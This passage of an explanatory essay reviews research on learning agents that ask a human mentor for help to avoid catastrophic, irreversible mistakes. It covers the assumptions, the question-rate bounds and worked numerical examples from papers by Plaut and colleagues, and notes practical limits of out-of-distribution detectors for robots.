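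The proof depends on which models the agent can consider. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that Bayesian methods of this kind need a prior that includes the true world or a close approximation. If the archive example lacked the third model, the worst case for deleting would be a reward of 1, and the agent would delete the photographs. More pessimism wouldn't help, because it only makes the agent consider more models from the class the designer supplied.

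In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) raise the further objection that reward guarantees like Cohen's compare the agent with the mentor from whatever state the agent has reached. If one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, an agent that takes the second still counts as successful by this measure, because the mentor could do no better from then on.

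The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues describes an agent that doesn't use a world model. The agent asks for help when its situation is too far from earlier ones in which the mentor chose the action it is considering. The main assumption is that advice carries over between similar situations. If the mentor chose an action in one situation, using it in another reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × the distance between them, for some constant L. The paper also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

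The agent asks at random moments to learn the mentor's policy, which limits how many mistakes it makes. The distance check limits the harm from each mistake. If n numbers describe each situation, then over T steps the gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)). The number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), so the share of steps on which the agent asks falls towards zero.

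If we ignore constants and logarithms, this means about 100,000 questions in a million steps when one number describes the situation. With ten numbers, it means about 720,000, and the factor that shrinks the gap is still 0.52. Camera images and written instructions usually need far more than ten numbers, so the guarantee is of little practical use for them.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, without a learnable class, no agent can in the worst case both avoid catastrophe and ask only rarely. Suppose the possible situations fall into 1,000 sections, each with its own safe action, and the agent can't use advice about one section to infer anything about the others. An agent that has asked about 100 sections has to guess in the other 900. If L is 1, the average risk of catastrophe from a wrong guess is only 1 in 4,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses over a million steps, so a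 catastrophe is almost certain.

The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to agents whose actions permanently change their situation. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so an agent that ruins its prospects counts as a failure. The agent's average shortfall per step falls to zero. The agent also asks fewer questions, but with ten numbers it still asks about 530,000 in a million steps.

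Both results require the mentor's policy to be in the known class. If it isn't, the limit on the number of mistakes no longer holds. The distance check still keeps each mistake small if the similarity assumption is true, but small risks can add up over a long deployment.

The check also needs a measure of distance that reflects real differences in danger. Plaut and colleagues suggest using a detector of unfamiliar inputs, and two scores that Keller and colleagues built for robots are candidates. But the faster of the two did no better than chance at detecting an error when the robot's sensors reported its gripper 3 cm from its true position. A separate score that used only the robot's own position readings detected the error perfectly.
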